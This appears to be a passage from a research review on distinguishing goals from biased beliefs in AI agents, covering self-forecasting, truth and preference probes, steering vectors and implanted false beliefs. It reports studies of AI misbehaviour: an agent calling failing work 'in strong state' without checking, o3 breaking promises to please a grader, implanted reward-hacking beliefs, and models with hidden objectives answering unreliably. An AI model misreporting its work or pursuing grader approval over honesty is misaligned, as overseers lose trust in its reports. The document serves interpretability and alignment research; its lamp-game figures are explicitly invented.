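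| Average forecast of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Searching the finished repair for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

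The forecasts for finished repairs were 34 to 55 points too high. Holding the actions fixed didn't remove the skew, so it counts as a biased belief under the controllability test.

The models were also too optimistic about each other's work. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's repairs succeeded more often in the full set, so both models were right to rate them higher, but all four averages were far above the success rates in that set. A goal of succeeding at one's own task would not explain optimism about another model's repairs, although a general tendency to approve plausible code might.

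### What failure does to these forecasts

Results on the update-resistance test are less consistent. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models that controlled simulated agents began almost certain of success and lowered their forecasts as they worked, but the forecasts were still too high at the end. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, forecasts also fell during the work, but they fell about as much for repairs that would succeed as for those that would fail, so the models were learning little about which repairs were going wrong. Confidence was high again when new copies of the models reviewed the finished repairs.

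To study repeated failure, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident and reduced the share of contracts it accepted to about half. GPT-4.1 barely changed. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

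Nine contracts are too few to show that a belief resists evidence. Suppose a model starts with an 80% estimate of success, held as firmly as if it had seen ten earlier attempts. After four successes and four failures, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate only to 67%. GPT-4.1's forecasts changed less than in this example. A longer series would show whether they eventually fell.

The contracts also provide evidence that the models acted on their stated forecasts. Given their own estimates, their decisions were roughly what a rational but cautious agent would choose. They accepted bad contracts mainly because they overestimated their chances of success. When Sonnet 3.5 started accepting half the contracts, its forecasts were still too high, but its caution offset them, so its acceptance rate alone could wrongly suggest that it had learned its true success rate.

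Overconfidence can also last because an agent doesn't look for contrary evidence, or explains it away. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a research agent that called its work "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It made such claims after changing its code or starting a new job, without checking the results. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training instead of the approach.

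Training on actual outcomes can improve a model's predictions of its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured how well an agent's forecasts at the first step separated tasks it would complete from those it wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent scored 0.56 before training and between 0.64 and 0.70 after. This supports treating self-forecasts as beliefs that evidence can improve, although a model can get better at telling which tasks it will complete without becoming less overconfident.

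### Giving a model a stake in the outcome

A model's overconfidence about its own work is only indirect evidence that its goals affect its forecasts. The model may overestimate its success because it misjudges difficulty or because it learned to write confidently. A more direct test would change the model's goal while keeping the evidence the same.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) tested a different kind of incentive by letting some models bet on their predictions. Over four rounds with feedback, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2% with betting and from 79.4% to 82.3% without it. Each condition had only nine runs. The bets also rewarded correct predictions whatever the answer was, so they gave the models no incentive to favor one outcome over another.

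Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding prompt comes closer. It told the reviewing model to look for problems, and forecasts for finished repairs fell by 12 to 15 points. GPT's forecasts fell almost equally for repairs that worked and repairs that didn't, as if the instruction had simply made the model more negative. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for faulty repairs, which suggests that the search turned up real evidence, although these differences were not statistically significant. The bug-finding reviewers also took more steps, so the prompt changed what they saw as well as their goal.

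An experimenter could avoid this problem by giving two copies of a model the same finished repair and the same notes on it, with no chance to investigate further. One copy would earn a bonus if the repair passed its tests, and the other would earn one if it failed. Each copy would then forecast the test result, and its forecast would not affect its bonus. If the forecasts differed, the assigned goal would have distorted the model's beliefs, much as the preference does in a generalised free energy agent.

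## Have goals and beliefs been found as separate representations?

Researchers have found patterns inside trained networks that track where an object is, what the network will do next, whether a statement is true and how much the network prefers one task to another. They have changed networks' behaviour by editing some of these patterns. But no published study seems to have applied the controllability test or the update-resistance test to an internal representation.

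Existing experiments cover only parts of the controllability and update-resistance tests. Most show that editing a representation changes what an agent does, which would happen whether the representation was a goal or a belief. Fewer test whether the edit also changes the agent's forecasts. Experiments that give a model contrary evidence mostly measure what it writes afterwards, not what happens to the representation.

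### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a small area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the top-right corner instead of the cheese. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

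About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids that correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these grids, the high values followed the cheese when it moved. When the researchers raised a single activation, out of 32,768 across all the grids, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

A control experiment replaced the activations in all 11 grids with activations from other mazes. The network's most probable move at the key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than any edit did, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

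Mini and colleagues describe the 11 grids as representations of a goal, but the grids seem closer to a belief about where the cheese is. An agent that wanted cheese and was wrong about its location would also go to the wrong place. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the network did not head for the implied location, much as it sometimes does not head for real cheese. The edit seems to have changed the network's belief about where the cheese was without strengthening its goal of reaching it.

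These edits cover only the part of the controllability test about effects on actions, because the network outputs moves and not forecasts. On the update-resistance test, the grids behave like a belief because they track the cheese's location. The network's tendency to head for the corner would count as a goal, because it persists even when cheese is visible elsewhere. But it could also be a fixed belief that cheese is found in the corner, which the network could not correct because its training was over.

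The same ambiguity appears in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to read an agent's position, target location and planned moves. It classes the target location as a belief about the environment, although Mini and colleagues would presumably call it a goal representation.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how it works. They trained one probe to read from the network's activations, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. A second probe read the direction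 from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both probes far outperformed probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had worked out these directions itself.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which it normally took, and a longer one. They added the probes' vectors to its activations so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use and the start of the long route as part of its plan. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

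| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent walks the long route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box along the long route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Agent pushes a box along the long route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plan is a forecast of what the agent will do and where the boxes will go, and it comes true because the agent carries it out. This resembles the optimistic-prior design, in which predicting an arm movement produces it. But in the successful trials the agent still got every box onto a target. The edit changed its route but not its goal, so the probes seem to have found a representation of a means to the goal.

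The plans also respond to evidence. In an example from Bush and colleagues, the agent starts on an obvious route, apparently finds it blocked, and switches to a longer one. Under the update-resistance test, a plan would therefore not count as a fixed goal, even though it controls what the agent does.

One of their examples happens to resemble the controllability test. The network still formed plans in levels with no agent on the board. If these plans are forecasts, they predict pushes that nobody can make, which would count as a biased belief. But the network may have been computing what an agent would do if there were one, or such an unfamiliar board may have disrupted its computation.

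### Truth probes

Researchers usually read a language model's beliefs by training a probe on the activations produced by true and false statements. Such a probe could in principle supply the forecasts that the controllability test needs, but only if it measures the same thing from one question to the next.

Probes that detect truth in one kind of statement often fail on another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 rated nearly all true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. An investigator who used an early layer might conclude that a model was optimistic when asked whether a project would succeed and pessimistic when asked whether it would not fail.

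*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that the direction separating correct from incorrect answers differs from task to task. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises a middle position held by other researchers, that some truth directions work across many subjects and others only within one. A skew that appears for controllable outcomes but not for the weather might therefore mean only that the probe works on one subject and not the other.

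Beliefs also predict actions. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) measured which of two competing beliefs a model's activations favoured as it generated an answer, and found that the favoured belief matched the action the model then selected. A representation that predicts or even controls a choice is therefore not necessarily a goal.

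### Preference, value and valence

Probably the best evidence so far for an internal preference comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks, and estimated each task's utility from the choices. They trained a probe to predict these utilities from the models' activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

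The probe's direction also controlled Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task's description and subtracted it from the other's. The model chose the first task about 1% of the time at one extreme and about 99% at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

The probe's direction seems to track how the model, in its current role, evaluates a task, and not just whether the subject is one the model tends to like. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe's ratings of harmful tasks went from 4.5 points below those of harmless tasks to 1.2 points above. A probe trained on a separate program that encodes only the content of the text did not show this reversal.

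This is good evidence for the action part of the controllability test. To complete the test, an experimenter would also have to show that the same steering doesn't change the model's forecasts. The change of character is a weak test of update resistance, because an instruction to be evil gives a model new preferences but no evidence about what will happen.

*The Value Axis* (2026) comes closest to the forecast part. Its researchers took 400 partial solutions to problems from a mathematics competition and asked the model Qwen3, ten times for each, whether the answer would probably be correct. Steering towards higher value made the model say yes more often. When they reversed the question, the same steering made it say yes less often, so the steering wasn't just making the model more likely to say yes to any question.

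Each pair of answers concerned the same partial solution, so only part of the action was fixed, and the model may have expected to finish the work better. If the effect remained for completed solutions, the direction would count as a biased belief. Another useful test would be whether the direction also raises forecasts of things the model can't influence, such as the weather.

Other studies look for valence, or how good or bad something seems. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers added a valence vector while a model processed visits to a zone, then measured whether the model favoured that zone. In the three models tested, the effect was about as large for visits by a character called Maya as for the model's own visits (0.99 to 1.08 times the size). If the vector represented only the model's own enjoyment, Maya's visits should have mattered less. The result fits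 a belief that the zone is good, which anyone's visit could support, although the model's own visits counted somewhat more in another set-up.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its behaviour. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) objects that such representations might respond to a topic, or to a word like "rejected", rather than to how good or bad the event is (its valence). Its experiments on smaller models kept the topic the same and reversed the outcome, and the signal reversed more often than chance would predict. This is evidence that the signal tracks valence, but it doesn't show whether a negative signal means that the model dislikes an outcome or expects one.

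Some readable patterns barely affect behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) finds a direction in Gemma that separates final gains and losses from those that exist only on paper. Steering along it left the median bet unchanged at every strength tested. The direction may represent a fact about the situation without serving as a goal, or the model may not use it when it bets.

### Implanting false beliefs and arguing against them

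In the closest work to an update-resistance test, researchers deliberately give a model a false belief and then try to persuade the model that it is false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote 24 false claims, from a plausible one about a golfer's career to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, a language model wrote about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

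One false claim implanted through training was that Kansas voters had narrowly removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. Voters had rejected the change. The trained model kept asserting the false result after the researchers told it that it had just learned something untrue. It also did so throughout a four-turn debate with another model, citing invented details about turnout in rural counties. Most of the implanted beliefs were similarly robust, except the most absurd ones. Models given a false claim only in their instructions often abandoned it.

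The model's belief in the false claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. An investigator who had used only the debate might have concluded that the model had a goal. The same belief can therefore pass or fail the update-resistance test depending on how the model receives the evidence.

Slocum and colleagues ran the control that this result needs. They gave the original model a search result supporting the false claim, and for most kinds of claim its answers changed about as much. Models seem to accept detailed documents in their context, whether those documents are right or wrong. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that one carefully refined piece of fabricated evidence raised GPT-5's belief score for misinformation to 85.4%. A model that changes its answers in response to such evidence may only be following its sources, and its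 original belief might return once the document is removed.

A belief can also be hard to change because much else depends on it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) contrasts an everyday belief, such as where a friend lives, with the belief that the Earth is round, which few people would revise because of one contrary report. The documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiment gave each false claim causes, consequences and experts, which may have made it harder to dislodge.

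Another worry is that the model is playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether an implanted belief is sincere is about as hard as checking any other belief. Slocum and colleagues compared their trained models with one instructed to pretend. When a false answer would have caused real harm, the instructed model mostly stopped pretending, while the trained models kept giving the false answer for the more plausible claims. If the trained models had only wanted to repeat the claim, the prospect of harm should have given them a reason to stop.

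### What happens to the belief inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes to the edited models. For all but the most absurd claims, the probes mostly rated the false version true and the true version false. But the probes gave much the same result for models that had been given the claim only in their instructions, and those models' beliefs collapsed under pressure. A truth probe's reading therefore doesn't predict how well a belief will survive a challenge.

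A stricter probe, trained specifically to identify implanted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. The model may still have believed some of the falsehoods the probe detected, since the probe might have picked up traces of the artificial documents.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measures how much of an old belief remains after training against it. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts and never admit that they were false, then measured how far a truth probe still rated the true statement above the false one. The more of the true belief survived, the more misaligned the model became, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions.

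This is an internal measure of resistance to an order rather than to evidence. An order to say that something is true is no reason to believe it, so a model that keeps its old belief may be responding sensibly. The researchers also wrote documents describing a world where the false fact was true, and training on those imitates contrary evidence more closely.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in a test to score well, as acceptable. The model endorsed this view under questioning and in debate. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems, hoping it would cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways, but the implanted belief did not have the intended effect.

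The model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models trained without them, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A similar message in the prompt during the same kind of training did prevent the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed to override an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. When they taught the model a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, later training brought out those views as expected. An old association can therefore continue to affect a model's behaviour even when its answers express the opposite belief.

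### Edits that change both beliefs and preferences

Both tests depend on changing one thing while holding others fixed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) show in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that this is hard to do with synthetic documents. They trained the chat model Qwen3-14B on documents describing AI systems with particular habits, such as promoting themselves. The training also raised the probability the model assigned to fictional things being real, from 3% to 53% for Tyrell Corporation, a science fiction company, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter.

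The model's preferences also became less consistent. A score measured how decisively it chose between pairs of items, from 0 for a coin toss to 100 for always choosing the same one. The score fell from 65 to 33 for Qwen and from 85 to 42 for a larger Llama model. The scores fell only to 45 and 73 when the researchers instead trained an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to chat, and added the resulting change in weights to the finished model.

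An experimenter who implants a belief and sees different choices therefore can't assume that the model's preferences stayed the same. This matters for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which changes a model's beliefs to reveal a goal. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards finishing the task, while the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses this. If the model's goal is a high grade, the two copies should behave differently.

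The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training, before any safety training. A late version broke a promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results suggest that training strengthened a tendency to pursue the grader's approval, which persisted when beliefs about the grader changed. They don't show where in the network that tendency is, or whether approval is an end in itself or a means to something else.

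Both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise more often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient by discussing it so much. Comparing the two copies removes only the effects that are the same for both sets.

### Values that already contain a probability

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026) found a small group of "value neurons" whose activity predicts how much reward a model will get from its current position. They also found neurons that track the difference between expected and actual progress. The value neurons were good predictors of the model's confidence.

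That is to be expected if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, because the expected reward then equals the probability of being correct. With other rewards, the expected reward and the probability differ. A neuron that tracks value would respond equally in the eager gambler and the optimistic one, who both valued their gamble at 1.5. If the neuron's activity rose, an investigator couldn't tell whether the model had become more optimistic or had started to care more.

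*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tries to separate the two influences by steering models towards emotions such as fear and fitting their choices between a gamble and a sure amount. Its formula has one curve for how the model weighs probabilities and another for how it values money, but a change in one curve can offset a change in the other. Suppose one agent uses the stated probability and dollar amount unchanged, while another squares both. The first agent switches from a 50% chance of $100 to the sure amount when that amount reaches $50. The second scores the gamble at 0.25 × 10,000, or 2,500, and scores a sure $50 at 2,500 too, so it switches at the same point. The same is true for every gamble of this kind, so only the randomness in the agents' choices could distinguish them.

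### Directions that do several jobs

Gilg and colleagues' preference direction also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. The models may prefer saying true things, in which case it is still a preference direction, or the direction may represent something broader, such as whether a response is appropriate. If steering along the direction raised a model's forecast of success, the goal might have distorted the forecast, or the steering might have made any statement seem truer.

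*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a direction that failed a check of this kind. Researchers took the average difference between answers in which a model claimed to be conscious and those in which it denied being conscious. Steering along this direction made two models rate themselves higher on having feelings, but it also raised their ratings for holding a passport or a driver's licence by almost the same amount. The direction seems to have made the models say yes to claims about themselves, so the researchers drew no conclusions about consciousness.

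### Agents with no forecast to skew

A network that learns from rewards needs to choose good actions, but it may not need to predict what will happen. The maze solver could learn "move towards the cheese" without ever representing its chance of getting there. If so, the controllability test has nothing to measure. A probe might still predict from the activations whether the network will reach the cheese, even if the network never uses such a prediction, because the positions of the walls and the cheese carry much of that information.

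Many reinforcement learning methods train an estimate of future reward alongside the policy. This estimate is a kind of forecast, but it has the same problem as the value neurons because it combines how likely an outcome is with how much reward it brings.

The Sokoban player learned to represent where the boxes would go, which shows that an agent can develop forecasts without being trained to produce them. Those forecasts concern its own moves and their effects. An investigator could use them to study how the agent plans to reach its goal, but they don't include a probability of success, or a forecast of anything outside the agent's control to compare them with.

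## How would one run both tests on an internal representation?

An investigator who has found a candidate direction in a network's activations could steer along it and record how the network's actions and forecasts change. This proposed procedure combines existing methods.

### The procedure

Suppose a language model plays a game with a lamp that lights 70% of the time when the switch is on and 30% of the time when the switch is off. The model expects the lamp to light more often than it should, and the investigator wants to know whether a direction in the model's activations represents a goal or a biased belief.

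1. Choose outcomes with known frequencies. Some should be outcomes the network can influence, some should be good outcomes it can't influence, such as dry weather, and some should be neutral, such as whether a serial number is even.
2. Find a candidate direction using separate tasks, for example by averaging the difference in activations between games the network expects to win and games it expects to lose.
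3. Steer along the direction at several strengths, forwards and backwards. Each time, record the network's actions, its forecasts of outcomes it can influence, the same forecasts after a coin toss has set the action, and its forecasts of outcomes that no action affects.
4. Show the network increasing amounts of contrary evidence, such as 16, 64 and 256 results, and record its actions and every forecast again. The evidence should make the wanted outcome rarer without changing how much the action matters. Otherwise the network loses its reason to act.
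5. Repeat the measurements with the controls.

The investigator should record changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a bias that multiplies all odds by 4 adds 1.39 to every forecast, however likely the outcome was to begin with.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works more reliably when the individual differences averaged into the steering vector point in similar directions. The investigator can check this before steering to identify poor candidates.

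| Representation | Actions | Forecast when the network acts | Forecast with the action fixed | Forecast of uncontrollable outcomes | After contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure goal | Change | Rises only as far as the new actions explain | No change | No change | Forecasts match the evidence, but the change in actions remains |
| General optimistic belief | Change only if the new forecasts favour it | Rises | Rises | Rises | The rise fades |
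| Illusion of control | Shift towards the action the network overrates | Rises | Rises for the overrated action | No change | The rise fades |
| Asymmetrically updated belief | Change only if the new forecasts favour it | Rises | Rises | Rises if the network learned about them in the same way | Forecasts stay too high after mixed results and fall after unbroken failure |
| Mixture of goal and optimistic belief | Change more than the new forecasts explain | Rises more than the new actions explain | Rises | Rises | The rise fades, but the change in actions remains |

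Beliefs affect actions too, so a change in actions isn't enough to show that the direction encodes a goal. The investigator can show the unsteered network enough favourable results that its forecasts for fixed actions match the steered network's. If the steered network still acts differently, the direction does more than change those forecasts.

### Steering while the evidence arrives

The usual way of steering, which adds the vector throughout the network's reading and answering, would spoil the update-resistance test. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave language models up to 128 examples of a personality in the prompt while steering them towards or away from it. A simple formula predicted the log-odds that a model would answer in character:

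log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to each case. Steering and evidence add together, so evidence never removes the steering term. If steering multiplies the odds by 4 and contrary evidence lowers the unsteered forecast to 0.10, the steered forecast will still be 0.31. Constant steering can therefore make an ordinary belief look like one updated unevenly on good and bad news.

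Adding the vector only once, before the evidence, causes the opposite problem. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with beliefs about a biased coin in *Same Answer, Different Future*. In two models with 8 billion parameters, at most 12% and 24% of the vector's effect remained after 16 new tosses, compared with 42% and 43% of the effect of a real record of tosses. The vector's effect persisted after a neutral passage of the same length. In a third model, the vector's effect lasted about as well as a real record's did. A belief an investigator has just written into the activations may therefore change more easily in response to new evidence than one the network formed itself.

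The investigator should therefore also show the evidence to the unsteered network and measure how far its activations lie along the direction. This measurement should fall along with the forecasts if the direction represents a belief, and stay the same if it represents a fixed goal.

Li and colleagues also provide a graded score for resistance. They vary the proportion of heads in an old record and in m new tosses, then estimate how strongly the final forecast depends on the old proportion (a) and on the new one (S). The weight of the old belief, in tosses, is

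w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. A forecast that ignored the new tosses would have an S of zero and an infinite w.

The nine real models tested were far from ideal. They gave 64 tosses a weight of 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them one by one, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Told to treat the chance of heads as a fixed number, no model revised it when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, but four did when asked about the next toss, so the same belief could pass or fail the update-resistance test depending on the question. A fair comparison therefore needs a neutral belief given to the network in the same form and tested with the same question. Letting the network write out the totals before answering also helps. Three models that did so gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67.

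### An invented set of measurements

Suppose the investigator steers the lamp player and gets these results.

| Measurement | Unsteered | Steered | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network sets the switch to on | 0.50 | 0.88 | +2.0 |
| Forecast of light, network sets the switch | 0.50 | 0.74 | +1.0 |
| Forecast of light, coin toss sets the switch to on | 0.70 | 0.79 | +0.5 |
| Forecast of light, coin toss sets the switch to off | 0.30 | 0.41 | +0.5 |
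| Forecast of dry weather | 0.60 | 0.71 | +0.5 |

Halving the strength roughly halves the changes. None of 300 random directions changes the actions by more than 0.6 or a forecast by more than 0.2. Forecasts of neutral outcomes barely move. When the investigator asks for the chance that the lamp stays dark, the answer falls by as much as the forecast chance of it lighting rose.

The direction makes the network more optimistic, since it raises forecasts by about the same amount for the lamp and the weather. But this optimism can't explain the change in actions. Steering reduced the predicted effect of turning the switch on from a 40 to a 38 percentage point increase in the chance of light, which if anything is a reason to use the switch less.

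The forecast of 0.74 is what the network should expect given its other answers, because 0.88 × 0.79 + 0.12 × 0.41 = 0.74. The network is therefore predicting its own actions correctly. A forecast of 0.78 would have meant that it expected to turn the switch on about 97% of the time, more often than it does.

The investigator then adds the vector once and shows the network results in which light is 20 points rarer at each setting and dry days are also 20 points rarer. The average rise in the forecasts shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 after 16 results for each, 0.2 after 64 and less than 0.1 after 256. A belief with the weight of 32 observations would fade at about this rate. The change in actions stays at about 1.9 throughout, so the vector is still having an effect. Without steering, the network's forecasts settle close to the new frequencies, which counts against unequal learning.

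The direction therefore mixes a goal of lighting the lamp with a general optimistic belief. In a generalised free energy agent, whose preference distorts its forecasts, the rise would have remained. The investigator could try to split the direction by removing the part that affects weather forecasts. If the rest still changed the actions without raising the fixed-action forecasts, it would be a better candidate for the goal.

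### How large an effect needs to be

Pushing a network's activations in almost any direction changes its answers somewhat. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector meant to make a model less sycophantic with 320 random vectors. The random vectors had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, and one in twenty had more than half of it, but none matched it.

Luo and colleagues adjusted each vector until it disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. This is a stronger control than using vectors of equal length, which can disturb a network to very different degrees. The researchers also found that 100 random directions were too few for the strict significance test they had planned, which needed about 300. In their data, an effect had to be about twice the random average to exceed 95% of the random directions. That figure comes from one behaviour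 in one model, so an investigator would have to measure it again for each network.

A direction can outperform random ones without being the right one. In the same experiment, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general reason. Some directions have no effect on later layers, at least for small changes, so adding any of them to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect.

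The experiments are less convincing than the argument. Two sentiment vectors that pointed partly in opposite directions produced similar text, but opposite vectors should have opposite effects if they work at all. Perhaps neither vector changed the sentiment much.

A verdict of "pure goal" also requires two forecasts not to move, and a noisy experiment could easily miss a small change. The investigator should decide beforehand what counts as no change, say less than 0.2 in log-odds, which would move a forecast from 0.50 to at most 0.55. The experiment should then include enough questions to rule out a larger change. Luo and colleagues recommend planting an effect of known size and checking that the experiment detects it.

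### How steering can mislead

A vector may act on the form of an answer, such as its letter, instead of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) derived vectors from questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters. With one new assignment, steering moved the models' preferences by 3.00 towards the letter that had meant the target answer, and by 0.33 away from the target answer itself. On a different set of moral judgments, steering mostly followed the meaning. The problem appeared mainly in later layers, so one should steer at an earlier layer if possible, and collect the lamp player's forecasts in several answer formats.

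Reversing the question catches a related mistake. Luo and colleagues tested vectors meant to make two models stick to the facts when a user disagreed. The vectors improved the models' scores in all four comparisons when the user was wrong, but in three they lowered the scores when the user was right, as if the models had simply become more contrary.

Strong steering can also damage the network, and a network that can't read the evidence will seem to resist it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) looked for steering strengths that changed seven behaviours in four models without lowering scores on three standard tests by more than a set limit. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 chosen settings still met both conditions on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did, but accuracy on a mathematics test not used to choose the settings fell by 10 points on average.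 The investigator should therefore check that the steered network can still read a table of results and do the arithmetic.

Multiple-choice results may not carry over to ordinary writing. Raj's vectors could both increase and reduce hallucination on multiple-choice questions, but in longer answers hallucination rose slightly whether the vector was meant to increase or reduce it.

A harder problem is that steering may produce the expected result through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions often create activations unlike any that occur naturally, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes not. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes in four language models to see whether investigators could detect their use. Measuring how far the altered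 activations were from natural ones didn't help, and on one task it did worse than chance. Testing whether the result depended on unusual activity in later layers worked well when individual neurons were unusually active, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions seemed to depend on such unusual activity, but the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention in a Qwen model. Vectors that an algorithm had tuned to produce the desired answer were especially likely to use the planted routes, so a simple average difference is probably a safer starting point.

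If a network outputs only moves, the investigator would also need a probe to read its forecasts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that some truth probes respond to how likely a sentence is, or to whether the model is following instructions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that probes can fail on negated statements and on questions from a different exam. The investigator should check a forecast probe on reversed outcomes, and on outcomes the network can and cannot control, before trusting it.

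### Networks with a known answer

The best check on the procedure would be to run it on networks trained to have a particular goal or bias. Yang and colleagues' method for removing luck from a sequence model could supply a matched pair of them. In one of their examples, one action yields a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, while another always yields 10. A researcher could train two models on the same records to predict both actions and results, one with Yang and colleagues' constraint and one with ordinary return conditioning.

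Changing the target should then change the constrained model's actions, while its forecast of winning 100 after the risky action stays at 0.01. The procedure should classify that target as a pure goal. In the ordinary model, a target of 100 also raises the forecast to 1, so the procedure should detect both effects. If it classifies the targets in both models the same way, it is faulty.

For language models, researchers could implant a false belief about the lamp with synthetic documents and train a separate copy to seek light. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours that could serve as further test cases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that such a model should keep its general abilities, or researchers will learn little from it about ordinary networks.

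Success on one such model wouldn't be enough. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the training method strongly affects how well an interpretability tool can read an implanted quirk, even when the quirk is equally strong in the models' behaviour. Asking a model about its goals can't replace these tests. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a model trained to have a hidden objective gave unreliable answers to 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training.

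### Evidence in the prompt and evidence in training

A list of failures in the prompt can lower the lamp player's forecasts for one conversation, but it doesn't change the weights. If earlier training gave the network a goal of lighting lamps, that goal will still be there in the next conversation. Further training changes the weights and can change goals as well as beliefs.

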